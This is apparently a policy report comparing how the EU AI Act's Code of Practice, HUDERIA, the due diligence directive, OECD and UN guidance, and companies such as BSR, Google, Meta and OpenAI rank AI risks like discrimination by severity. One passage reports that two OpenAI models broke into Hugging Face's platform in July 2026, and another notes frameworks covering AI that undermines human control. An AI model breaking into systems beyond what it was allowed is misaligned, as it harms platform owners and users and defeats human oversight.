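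**Platform law** covers the relevant harms but applies to few of the relevant companies. The DSA explicitly requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, whether or not the risk is new. Hacker and colleagues therefore think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. But it applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If a model runs inside a search engine of that size, the search engine's owner must assess the effects. If 5,000 recruitment firms use the same model, none of them is a very large platform, so the DSA does not require them to assess its effects.

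The DSA can cover serious harms from models built into platforms. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, which is built into the social network X and produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company in this position can normally presume that its DSA assessment also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This works only if the platform examines what the model does as well as what users post. According to an early analysis that CDT cites, platforms concentrated on users in the first round of DSA reports.

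The DMA adds almost nothing here. It regulates gatekeepers' core services and, as CDT points out, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

Together, these laws cover privacy fairly well and platforms in part, but they leave a large gap for discrimination through ordinary business products. This gap undermines the chairs' second reason for moving discrimination off the list, though it does not by itself prove that the Code should fill it, since lawmakers could extend the product rules or bring them into force sooner. *Civil society's urgent warning* adds that the Act requires providers to assess systemic risks even where other companies have duties to assess the same risks.

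The argument that other laws already cover discrimination was never applied consistently. Biological attacks and computer break-ins are already crimes, and nobody suggested removing them from the list for that reason. Criminal law punishes the attacker after the event, while the Code requires someone to look for the danger beforehand. Another law could replace a mandatory category for discrimination only if it required that too.

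### Whether bias grows with capability

If "specific" refers to the level of risk, it matters whether more advanced models discriminate more. CDT argued that they sometimes do, citing a 2024 study of dialect prejudice by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. The researchers gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, and compared what the models inferred about the speakers. CDT summarized the study as showing that larger models could understand African American English better and still be more prejudiced against it.

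This is good evidence against the assumption that bias disappears as models improve. It is weaker evidence about today's frontier models because the study examined one American dialect in models that companies have since replaced, and because larger models are not always more capable.

Hacker and colleagues reviewed a wider set of studies and called the findings mixed. Some work by Anthropic suggested that training with feedback from people or other AI models could reduce explicit bias in larger models. A 2024 study by Jeong and colleagues found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context, and that greater scale did not guarantee fairness. Other research found that implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations and choices rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seemed to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. The review also included a 2025 paper by Xuechunzi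 Bai and colleagues whose title states its finding, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

If bias becomes less explicit as models improve, it also becomes harder for customers to find. A recruitment firm might ask a model whether women make worse engineers, get an answer that shows no bias, and conclude that the model is safe to use. The firm would need to compare the model's decisions on hundreds of matched CVs to find the bias. It would be cheaper for the model's provider to run this test once than for every firm to run it, although each firm would still have to check its own use.

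Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk. Their argument relies less on rates of bias than on people trusting advanced models more and using them for more things.

| | Older model | Newer model | Older model, if used as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from women | 100,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share unfairly marked down | 4% | 1% | 4% |
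| Women harmed | 4,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The newer model harms 25 times as many women as were harmed before it, but a quarter as many as an equally popular older model would harm. A defender of the filter would choose the comparison with the older model and say that the harm comes from popularity, not capability. A critic would answer that employers gave the newer model ten million applications because it was more capable. The Code does not specify which comparison a provider should make. The UN criteria require neither comparison, since the scope of the harm is 100,000 women whatever the cause.

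False statements raise a similar difficulty. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 gave false information 40% of the time and GPT-4 29%. Both models are now old, but if errors become rarer as models improve, the risk looks less specific to the frontier. The remaining errors may still do more harm, because they are better written, come with plausible sources and reach readers who are more trusting. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to treating such errors as a systemic risk under the Act.

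Other harms to rights may meet the frontier-capability requirement more easily than discrimination does. For example, a model might use a few photographs and old messages to work out where someone is hiding, a capability that weaker models may lack. Whether a risk is specific to frontier models varies from harm to harm, so it is misleading to ask this about "fundamental rights risks" as a class. For discrimination, the published evidence does not settle the question. A provider could learn more by running the same bias tests on its new model and its previous one, but it has little reason to do so if it can first exclude the risk from assessment.

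### Speculative and documented risks

Critics also said that the drafters had preferred speculative risks to documented ones. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, made this case in *EU AI Act* (2024) against the first draft, which still had discrimination on the main list. It called help with chemical and biological weapons a remote concern and loss of control "a speculative notion", and argued that nobody could meaningfully evaluate large-scale persuasion by testing a model alone. CDT (2024) similarly complained that the draft neglected documented risks to rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood".

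This criticism is about how much evidence there is for a risk, while the objection to the filter is about where the risk comes from. A risk can be well documented but unrelated to frontier capabilities, or specific to them but almost undocumented.

Hugging Face thought discrimination was better supported by evidence than most other entries on the list, but doubted that a provider could measure it outside a particular use. It wanted the list to include failures of AI-generated code in critical systems, careless use of personal data, and the combined effect of biases when many services rely on one model. It also argued that a list based on the largest developers' own safety plans would disadvantage smaller companies. That concern is reasonable, and it also suits Hugging Face's business. The company repeated its objection to the list in its comments on the third draft.

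The Center for Data Innovation wanted a similar priority for different reasons. It supported research into possible future dangers but thought binding duties should focus on risks that people had already observed. Under that rule, the case for putting discrimination on the mandatory list would be stronger than the case for including a biological attack. Most opponents of heavier regulation probably did not intend that result.

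The best reply is that some harms are too severe to wait for good evidence that a model can help cause them. If that evidence first came from an actual epidemic, it would come too late. A recital in the European Commission's Code adopts the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The UN guide's rule on severe but unlikely harms also supports the drafters.

In July 2026, it came to light that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's own platform. This was not a permanent loss of human control, but it makes "speculative" a poor description of that risk, which also weakens part of Hugging Face's case.

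However, the precautionary argument does not justify leaving out documented harms. Ignoring existing evidence is at least as dangerous as waiting for evidence of a harm that may be irreversible. Under the Code's precautionary recital, signatories should also consider how fast people are adopting models, as well as how fast the models are improving. Taking adoption seriously would strengthen the case for assessing discrimination, because wider adoption can turn a small bias into a very large number of rejected applicants.

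## Laws and standards that already sort risks by gravity, reach and reversibility

The AI Act already contains a severity test that requires no link to frontier capabilities. The Commission must use this test when adding to the list of high-risk uses of AI, such as CV sorting, but not when supervising how providers choose which model risks to assess. Other official bodies use similar factors to help companies set priorities or to advise governments on which uses of AI to restrict.

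### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use by delegated act if the use falls within an area that Annex III already covers and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights "equivalent to, or greater than" the risk from uses already on the list. According to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the article applies to Annex III from 2 December 2027.

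Article 7(2) sets out eleven criteria for judging the second condition. Four of them concern severity:

- the intensity of the harm, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group;
- how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out;
- how vulnerable or powerless they are in relation to the organisation using the system, for example because of their age or economic circumstances; and
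- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

The other seven are the system's intended purpose, how widely people use it, the data it processes, how autonomously it acts, evidence of past harm, its benefits, and the protection that EU law already gives.

Intensity corresponds to scale in the Guiding Principles, and the number of people to scope. The reference to one group goes further than the UN definition of scope. If a faulty translation tool fails most speakers of a small language, the Commission can count that against the tool even if there are few of them. Dependence is a separate criterion. Someone who needs housing benefit has nowhere else to apply for it, while a viewer can ignore a bad film recommendation.

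Under the reversibility criterion, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy to reverse. This rules out the argument that a faulty decision does little damage because a court could later overturn it. But every candidate for the list must already pose a risk of that kind, so the criterion hardly distinguishes one candidate from another. Neither a benefit payment that stops for a day nor a wrongful year in prison counts as easy to reverse, so the Commission has to distinguish them by the intensity of the harm.

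Two of the remaining criteria could count against adding a use. The Commission must consider the system's benefits, including benefits to society at large, whereas the Guiding Principles do not let a company offset harm to some people by helping others. The Commission must also consider whether existing EU law provides effective redress or substantially reduces the risk. The chairs of the Code relied on a similar argument when they removed discrimination from the main list. Under Article 7, however, other laws are only one factor among eleven, the protection must be effective, and a right to claim damages does not count as redress.

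The article does not assign weights to the criteria. The Commission decides by comparing the new use with those already on the list. Under the Guiding Principles, a harm's severity is relative to the company's other harms, but here every new use is compared with the same list. It is less clear which entries a new use must match. The list could grow quickly if matching the least serious entry is enough, while a requirement to match a typical entry means the Commission needs some idea of what is typical.

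The condition about areas can exclude a severe risk. The OECD's examples of potentially high-risk uses include mental health advice and companionship, particularly for minors. A companion chatbot for teenagers does not clearly fit any area in Annex III. If it fits none, the Commission could not add it under Article 7 however many teenagers it harmed, and the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to include it.

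Removing a use is harder than adding one. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk, judged by the same criteria, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

### Why the Act has no such test for model risks

The Commission uses the Act's criteria for general-purpose models to decide which models carry the systemic risk duties. The list in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) begins with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the computation used in training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of business and end users, but none of these criteria measures how badly a person could be hurt.

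The Act therefore has criteria for selecting models and separate criteria for selecting uses, but its only guide to which harms a model's provider must assess is the definition of systemic risk, which is linked to high-impact capabilities. Lawmakers may have decided not to extend the Article 7 test to harms because several of its criteria assume a product with a known purpose.

| Criterion in Article 7(2) | Could a regulator apply it to a model? |
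|---|---|
| Intensity, number of people, effect on one group | Yes, if the harm is described narrowly |
| Past harm and documented concerns | Yes, using incidents with similar models |
| Protection under existing EU law | Yes |
| Reversibility | Yes, but the special rule leaves little to decide |
| Dependence on the outcome | Only for a particular use |
| Vulnerability in relation to the organisation using the system | Only for a particular use |
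| Intended purpose | Hardly, since the model has no single purpose |

This explains why nobody could simply copy Article 7(2) into the rules on models, but not why those rules leave out intensity and reversibility, which a regulator could apply. A regulator could also adapt the last three rows by asking about foreseeable rather than intended uses.

EU legislators did something similar in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, they justified the ban by saying that these systems pose a "severe risk" to victims, can cause lasting psychological harm and "enable abuse at scale". These reasons resemble the severity criteria of scale, irremediability and scope, respectively, and do not depend on whether the most advanced models are any worse than older ones.

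The ban covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers systems for which the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, if the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law without intending anyone to make such images with it. The ban applies to AI systems and not to models on their own, but the same wording could work in a rule on which model risks to assess.

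### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has developed a method called HUDERIA for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies can use it. A general Methodology sets out the process, and the *HUDERIA Model* (2025) supplies questions and examples for the first step.

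Suppose a city wants a tool built on a language model to help decide which families get emergency housing. It would work through HUDERIA roughly as follows:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, the city looks for risk factors in the setting where it will apply the tool, in the tool's design and in the way its staff will use it. It then matches these factors to areas of concern, such as the rights of children.
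2. The city consults the people the tool could affect, including homeless families and the organisations that represent them.
3. In the impact assessment, it examines the possible harms in detail, for example what happens to a family that the tool wrongly ranks as a low priority.
4. It draws up a plan to reduce those harms and gives families a way to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy.

The city may need to return to the first step throughout the tool's life, because a change in the model or the housing rules can create new risks.

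The COBRA questions help users find factors that affect the "scope, scale, probability and reversibility" of harm, which are the three UN factors plus probability. One question is whether the system will play a significant role in a high-impact sector such as healthcare, and another is whether it will perform a high-impact function in any other sector. The second question covers systems that screening by sector alone could miss. The Council of Europe gives the example of a recruitment tool for the civil service, which could harm vulnerable groups although the sector is not critical to safety.

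Users answer several questions about scope, considering whether the system will affect people locally, nationally or globally, and how many. The examples range from a small charity's chatbot to an insurer's system covering 1.2 million policyholders and a digital identity platform affecting more than 50 million people. The charity supports survivors of domestic violence, so its chatbot could gravely harm the few people it reaches. The Council of Europe describes the charity's size by its 60 employees rather than by the number of survivors who use the chatbot, which a company would need to judge scope.

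Users must also estimate how long the effects could last, which is relevant to reversibility. The example of short-term effects is a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. Calling its effects short-term may be too optimistic, because a tenant who loses her home after a wrong answer could suffer for years. The example of long-term effects is a system that sorts visa and citizenship applications by risk.

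Other questions have little to do with ranking harms. The city would have to consider whether it could solve the problem without AI, whether anyone has validated similar tools for the same purpose, and whether the new tool would repeat the old system's flaws. The answers can show that a project is unnecessary, which a severity score would not.

COBRA fits a finished product better than a model. In the housing example, the model's provider could answer many of the design questions, such as those about training data and bias, but only the city knows how its staff will use the tool. To answer everything before release, a provider would have to anticipate how thousands of cities, banks and schools would use the model. The questions about reach assume that the system is fully deployed or scales as well as it can, so for a popular model the answer would nearly always be "global" and "very large".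 The method is more useful to a provider when it treats gradual release to a limited group as a safeguard, because a provider can limit release without knowing every later use.

HUDERIA is not legally binding, and it is neither a means of implementing the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, nor an aid to interpreting it. States that have joined the treaty can adapt HUDERIA or use another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk. The COBRA materials set no minimum standards, so the population sizes in the examples are not thresholds. A regulator that wanted to use HUDERIA to decide which categories of risk must be assessed would have to set a cut-off and give it legal force.

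### The due diligence directive after its amendment

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive has legal force. Under it, companies search broadly, then use severity and likelihood to choose which areas to assess in depth and which harms to address first.

The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSDDD Omnibus* describes the directive's 2024 text as a compromise reached after a long and intense process. In 2025 the Commission included the directive in a package of laws to be simplified, and the EU adopted the amendments on 24 February 2026 as *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026).

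The broad search and the in-depth assessment remain. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, a company that finds harms "equally likely or equally severe" in several areas may now first assess the areas that involve its direct business partners.

The word "or" in this rule could change the result. For example, an AI developer might find that workers at two firms could suffer equally severe injuries, with a chance of 1 in 100 at its own cleaning contractor and 1 in 2 at a subcontractor of its data-labelling supplier. Read literally, the rule would let the developer begin with the cleaners because the injuries are equally severe. In a statement for the minutes of the Council of the European Union, Germany, supported by the Netherlands, said it understood the two conditions as cumulative, so that a tie requires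 both equal severity and equal likelihood. This reading fits better with the rest of the directive, which combines the two factors, but a court could still follow the literal wording.

Even on Germany's reading, the rule makes closeness to the company a tie-breaker. According to Shift, the directive's recitals had excluded closeness from decisions about priority. The rule could lead a model provider to put risks at a direct customer ahead of those at a firm that reaches the model through two or three intermediaries, where the provider probably knows less about what is happening.

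The amendments also weakened enforcement by removing the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so each member state will decide whether companies that breach the directive can face civil liability (Clifford Chance, *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms*, 2026). Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and most duties apply from 26 July 2029 (EAPIL, *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, 2026).

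The largest change is that the directive covers fewer companies. An EU company now falls under it only if it has more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover. A company from outside the EU is covered only if it has more than €1.5 billion in turnover within the EU, as Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published* sets out. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, reports in *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD* that 1,447 corporate groups are still covered, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU. The number of EU groups covered fell by 71%, to 974.

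These thresholds do not exempt AI companies, so some model providers will be covered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft almost certainly exceed €1.5 billion in EU turnover through their other businesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably exceed it too, given their size. Mistral AI, as a French company, would also need more than 5,000 employees and is probably too small. An American developer with 2,000 staff and €2 billion in EU sales would be covered, but a French developer with the same staff and sales would not.

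However, applying the directive to model providers would add little to the assessment of models, because the directive mostly leaves out what customers do with a product. It could require a provider to examine injuries among data labellers in depth, but not to examine whether its model helps employers discriminate.

### The OECD's advice on priorities

The OECD includes customers' use of a product in due diligence. In its 2026 guidance on AI, it acknowledges that hundreds or thousands of a company's business partners may use a general-purpose system and cause harm with it. It says the company should begin with the areas of greatest risk, as under Principle 17, and consider both intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

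The guidance also suggests screening customers as a way to do this without predicting every use. A company can set criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigate those sales before approving them. If a prison service and a florist both want to buy access to the same model, the provider can spend its time on the prison service. Screening works less well for models that anyone can download, because the provider may never learn who the users are.

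The OECD gives examples of each severity factor. One example of scale is the use of AI to make explicit images of a person for blackmail. An example of scope is biased advice that leads a welfare service to stop payments to thousands of families, and an example of irremediability is a chatbot that recommends self-harm. Another example of scale is an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences. This is a use rather than a harm, since some of the sentences may be fair, so a company would still have to work out how often the system errs and by how many years.

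The OECD guidance is less definite about how to rank a severe but unlikely harm against a milder but likely one. The company must show that it is monitoring both and can respond to the risk it "considers most significant at that time". Because this leaves the choice to the company, two providers could rank the same pair of risks in opposite orders and both follow the guidance. The UN guide, by contrast, gives more weight to severity.

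In return, the OECD expects companies to justify their priorities. They should have a credible process for setting them and show progress against targets with deadlines. They can make the process more credible by consulting the people affected, including workers and trade unions, and by publishing their criteria and reasons. Once they have dealt with the most significant harms, they should move on to the others, as under the EU directive.

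The OECD also compares its guidance with other rules, and lists its step of identifying and assessing harm alongside Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. A provider could probably use much of the same evidence for both. But the OECD warns that the provisions it compares may differ in scope and nature, so ranking risks as it recommends would not automatically satisfy the Act.

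### What the UN report of 2026 asks of states

The UN human rights office has meanwhile turned its attention from companies to governments. The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, led to a report by the High Commissioner for Human Rights for the Council's 62nd session. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* gives the report's publication date as 18 June 2026.

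The report treats due diligence as an obligation of states under international law. García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age* that the duty arises when a state knows or ought to know of a risk, even if nobody has yet suffered harm. The High Commissioner argues that researchers have already documented algorithmic bias, discriminatory outcomes and errors from automation, so governments can't excuse inaction by claiming ignorance. This is a stronger argument for assessing discrimination than the Code's critics had in March 2025, because it requires only that the harm was foreseeable. The critics had to show that discrimination was a systemic risk under the AI Act.

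According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, states should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in use. The assessments should cover harms to groups and harms that build up over time, many of which would fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The High Commissioner applies the precautionary principle to the most sensitive areas: law enforcement, border control and migration, welfare and military applications. If a state can't effectively reduce the risk of using AI there, it should not use the system, or should prohibit that use. The decision depends on how much risk remains after safeguards, not only on how severe the harm would be without them. A welfare office could use a tool capable of grave errors if it could show that trained staff caught them in time. García Salamanca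 observes that this effectively makes the state prove that a system is safe, rather than making the people affected prove that it harmed them.

Under the recommendations, states should also regulate private companies across the AI value chain through binding rules, supervision and incentives, and supervisors should be able to require independent audits of high-risk systems. The High Commissioner cites the AI Act, the due diligence directive and South Korea's AI Basic Act as emerging regulatory models. But the recommendations listed by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre include no separate test for general-purpose models, so a government would still have to decide which of a model's risks to put on a mandatory list. García Salamanca also finds little on how to enforce these duties against a state that lacks the will or expertise to carry them out.

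In September 2026 the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers with a broader warning. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes the phrase "on the cusp of irreversible change". Here "irreversible" describes the technology's effect on the world as a whole, which may justify urgency but does not help a regulator choose between individual harms.

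### Who applies each test, and to what

| Instrument | Who applies the test | Coverage or order | Fit with a model that has no fixed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7(2) of the AI Act | The Commission | Coverage: whether a use joins the high-risk list | Poor, because it starts from the intended purpose |
| HUDERIA | Any government or company that chooses to | Neither by law; it guides the user's own assessment | Partial: the design questions fit, but many others need a known use |
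| Due diligence directive | Large companies | Order of action, and which areas a company examines in depth | Poor, because it mostly leaves out customers' use |
| OECD guidance | Companies, voluntarily | Order of action, and depth of assessment | Good, through foreseeable uses and screening of customers |
| UN report of 2026 | States | Coverage: which uses to restrict or prohibit | Partial: it includes developers but concentrates on uses |

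Public authorities can use the test to decide what the rules cover, while companies mostly use it to decide what to do first. This division is sensible because a company can later correct a mistake in its priorities, but could exempt itself if it decided what the rules cover. The Code departs from this division by letting providers judge which risks outside the fixed list are systemic.

The OECD's test fits general-purpose models best, but it is voluntary and has no cut-off. Article 7 has a cut-off, though it can be applied only when a model's use is known. A regulator could combine the two by describing a foreseeable harm from a model and asking whether it is at least as serious as the harms on an existing list.

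Whether a risk passes would depend heavily on the cases it is compared with. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail if compared with a chemical attack that kills thousands, but would almost certainly pass if compared with the uses in Annex III, because Annex III already covers CV sorting and one biased model can affect many CV-sorting tools at once. A regulator that chose the comparison cases would in effect set the threshold, so it should publish those cases and explain its choice.

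## How companies have ranked risks in practice

When a company applies the severity criteria itself, it also chooses what to assess and what to publish. In February 2025, BSR wrote that it and others had carried out many standalone human rights assessments of AI for companies, but that none had been published in full. In another report that month, BSR wrote that few were public and cited Microsoft's assessment of its cloud and AI business. The public evidence on how companies rank risks therefore comes mostly from one assessment of the whole sector, a few assessments of single products, AI developers' safety frameworks, and the risk reports that EU law requires from large online platforms.

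### BSR's assessment of generative AI

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers the whole sector, from the suppliers of training data to the people who use a chatbot. It treats the developers of "foundation models", roughly the providers of general-purpose models, as one part of the value chain.

BSR started from the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the main UN human rights treaties and the core labour conventions, and looked for ways generative AI could harm each. It used published research, interviews across the industry and confidential assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out in the previous two years. Because it couldn't consult everyone who might be affected, it spoke to academics and civil society organisations. It then applied the three severity factors, with special attention to vulnerable groups, and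 traced how each type of company could be connected to each risk.

The severity factors did little to separate the risks. So many people use generative AI that BSR judged the scope of a harm "almost always likely to be very large". Scale and irremediability depend too much on the situation to rate for a whole industry, so BSR considered them only "at a high level". It also found likelihood less informative than it would be for a single product. The result was six categories of rights that it calls especially salient, with no ranking among them. Its tables divide the six into 18 risks:

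| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | Stereotyped or hateful output; misrepresentation of groups; discrimination in decisions such as hiring; poor performance for some groups |
| Access to information | False output; disinformation; floods of synthetic content |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data; invasive data analysis; sexual images made without consent |
| Economic, social and cultural rights | Fewer jobs; use of creators' work; help with cyber-attacks |
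| Bodily integrity | Incitement of violence; help with attacks on individuals; failures of critical systems |
| Freedom of thought and opinion | Weaker critical thinking; personalised nudging |

Biological weapons are not in these tables. The report mentions "weapons acquisition" once, in a background list of dangerous capabilities, and is equally brief about models that gain power and resources. The omission is odd for a list based on severity, since few harms could be graver, more widespread or harder to reverse than an epidemic. BSR says it based its categories on its experience of assessing products and services. That probably explains the omission, because a company that commissions an assessment of a meeting summariser is unlikely to ask about epidemics. What a list includes depends on where its authors looked for risks, which is also why a hazard list can miss discrimination.

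BSR connects model developers to all 18 risks, but data suppliers to only 13. It describes six ways in which a developer can contribute to harm: weak or unsuitable safeguards, limits of its training methods, incomplete or overconfident testing, design choices, release decisions, and too little transparency. In the hiring example, the developer does not correct the model's preference for men's names, another company builds a CV-sorting tool on the model without checking for bias, and recruiters accept the results without much thought. BSR observes that many tests measure what a model can do rather than how it affects people. A developer whose model has passed such tests may therefore be too confident about risks to rights.

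BSR doubts that developers can deal with every risk in the model itself. A children's education chatbot should never produce the sentence "I will kill you", but a tool for novelists may need to. Training the model to refuse it everywhere would protect the chatbot's users but damage the novelists' tool. This is a good argument against requiring complete safeguards in the model, but a developer can still measure a risk that it can't fully remove.

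BSR is not a neutral judge of what developers can reasonably do. Its members include more than 100 of the largest technology companies, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and it thanks employees of Google and OpenAI for their input on its report. BSR's confidential work gives it information that outsiders lack, but readers cannot check how it used that information to choose the six categories.

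### Google's celebrity recognition tool

Assessments of single products give more definite results. In 2019 Google was developing a tool that would let film and television companies find celebrities in their footage, using a database of faces. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), the public summary of an assessment that Google paid for, names four issues as the most significant, without ranking them:

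- nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, so the database could include children, for example;
- a person's consent may be hard to obtain and record when several companies handle the footage;
- celebrities can be vulnerable, particularly if they also face hostility because of their sex, ethnicity or politics; and
- the severity of the risk depends on the footage.

The last point had the clearest effect on the product. BSR thought that mainstream film posed much less risk than news, user-uploaded videos or closed-circuit television. Google said it would limit the tool to professionally filmed material that the customer owned or had permission to use, which excluded surveillance footage. This limit apparently still allowed professionally filmed news, which BSR considered riskier.

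Google also planned to include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily seeking public attention, and to let celebrities opt out. It planned to sell the tool only to approved customers in entertainment, media and sport who had an acceptable use for it. Google later said in *Respecting rights* that the assessment had helped it build a product in a sensitive area and strengthened its management of human rights.

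But the summary describes only what Google intended to do. BSR did not examine data on the tool's accuracy, and it acknowledged that Google would have little insight into how customers used the tool. It also warned that if Google refused to sell to some customers, a less scrupulous competitor might sell to them instead.

A company can rank the risks of each product it assesses honestly and still have the wrong priorities overall if it assesses only its less important products. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI-Driven Advertising Practices* (2024) contrasts the published summary for this specialised tool with the lack of comparable information about Google's targeted advertising, which affects billions of people and is the company's main source of revenue. Google says it integrates human rights into its processes across the company. Even if it does,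 investors cannot tell from that answer which risks Google considers most severe in its largest business.

### Meta's end-to-end encryption

Meta asked BSR to assess a much larger change, its plan to extend end-to-end encryption across its messaging services. Only the people in an end-to-end encrypted conversation can read its messages, so Meta cannot scan them for abuse. BSR worked on the assessment from October 2019 to September 2021 (BSR, 2022). Meta (2022) says that BSR spoke to dozens of experts and organisations working on issues such as privacy, child protection and human trafficking.

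Severity was again hard to rate. Meta had more than 2.8 billion users, and people who had never used its services could also suffer, for example if others used a private group to plan an attack on them. BSR therefore expected almost every harm to have a very large scope. BSR normally estimates how likely a harm is to occur in the next five years, but it thought this would add little here because nearly all the harms were highly likely and many were already happening on WhatsApp.

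More usefully, BSR sorted harms by who causes them and how directly. A harm is "first-order" if it results directly from Meta's own action, "second-order" if it results directly from an action by a user or another organisation, and "third-order" if it results indirectly from such an action. For example, live video of child abuse sent over an encrypted call is second-order, while a terrorist attack planned in encrypted messages is third-order.

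Many of the most severe harms were second- or third-order, while the benefits, such as protecting dissidents from arrest, were often first-order. BSR insisted that this did not justify prioritizing first-order harms. The same reasoning applies to a provider whose model causes harm only through a customer's product.

BSR's announcement of its assessment, *A Human Rights Assessment of Meta’s Expansion of End-to-End Encryption*, lists child sexual abuse and exploitation first among the risks that encryption can make harder to detect, followed by hate speech, disinformation, human trafficking, illegal sales and terrorism. The announcement gives these as examples, so their order is not a severity ranking.

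Meta's *Independent Assessment* (2022) committed Meta to carrying out 34 of BSR's 45 recommendations in full and four in part, and to studying whether six more were feasible. Meta would take no further action on the remaining one. The recommendations included channels for users to report abuse and ways of detecting suspicious behaviour without reading messages. The assessment therefore influenced how Meta encrypted its services. It offers less evidence that severity can decide whether a company goes ahead at all, because Meta had already announced its plan and BSR supported encryption on human rights grounds.

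### What AI developers chose for their safety frameworks

AI developers use different methods to choose the risks covered by their safety frameworks, the documents in which they commit to testing new models for certain dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is unusually explicit about how the company chose its risks. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI fully tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

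Some of these conditions resemble the UN criteria. OpenAI's definition of "severe" combines scale with scope, and another condition mentions irremediability. But a risk has to meet every condition, whereas under the UN guide one factor can be enough. The "net new" condition is similar to the EU Code's filter for frontier capabilities, since it excludes harm that people could already do on the same scale without advanced AI. Measurability is unrelated to how victims are affected. If two risks are equally severe but OpenAI has a good test for only one, it fully tracks only that one.

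The three risks that passed were biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that improves itself. In the same revision, OpenAI took persuasion off the list and said it would handle that risk by other means, such as usage rules for its products. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework also covers weapons, cyber-attacks, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has concentrated on weapons and on AI that could automate research. Companies revise these documents often, so the comparison below holds only for the versions named.

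| Risk | BSR's 18 risks | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-improving AI or loss of control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Yes, as personalised nudging | No | Yes |
| Discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of privacy | Yes | No | No |

Only cyber-attacks appear in all three columns, but the harms differ. BSR writes mainly about scams, fraud and stolen data, while the frameworks focus on attacks that could do damage on a national scale.

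The developers in the table also test their models for bias and for leaks of personal data, and often publish some results when they release a model. But a poor result on one of these tests does not normally trigger the safeguards or delays that the frameworks require for a dangerous capability.

### Published lists of salient risks

Among the large developers, Meta has gone furthest in publishing a list of salient human rights risks. Its human rights report for 2022 included a company-wide list, with entries such as freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination. Meta has also published a summary of a separate assessment of its business in India by the law firm Foley Hoag, which interviewed 40 journalists, academics and members of civil society. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish an equivalent list. Older technology companies have dealt with investors and campaigners on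 human rights for longer, which may explain the difference.

A list of risks alone shows little about how a company chose them. The UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Statement of salient issues* asks companies to explain their conclusions to people outside the company and check whether they have missed anything. If the list is too long to report on concisely, the company may shorten it, for example by focusing on the most widespread harms, which disadvantages small groups.

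Alphabet, Google's parent company, describes its process but does not give a ranking of risks. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025), Alphabet says that its lawyers and regional experts assess "legal and policy risks" in new products and that a dedicated human rights programme manages due diligence. The lawyers could give little attention to a severe harm if it breaks no law.

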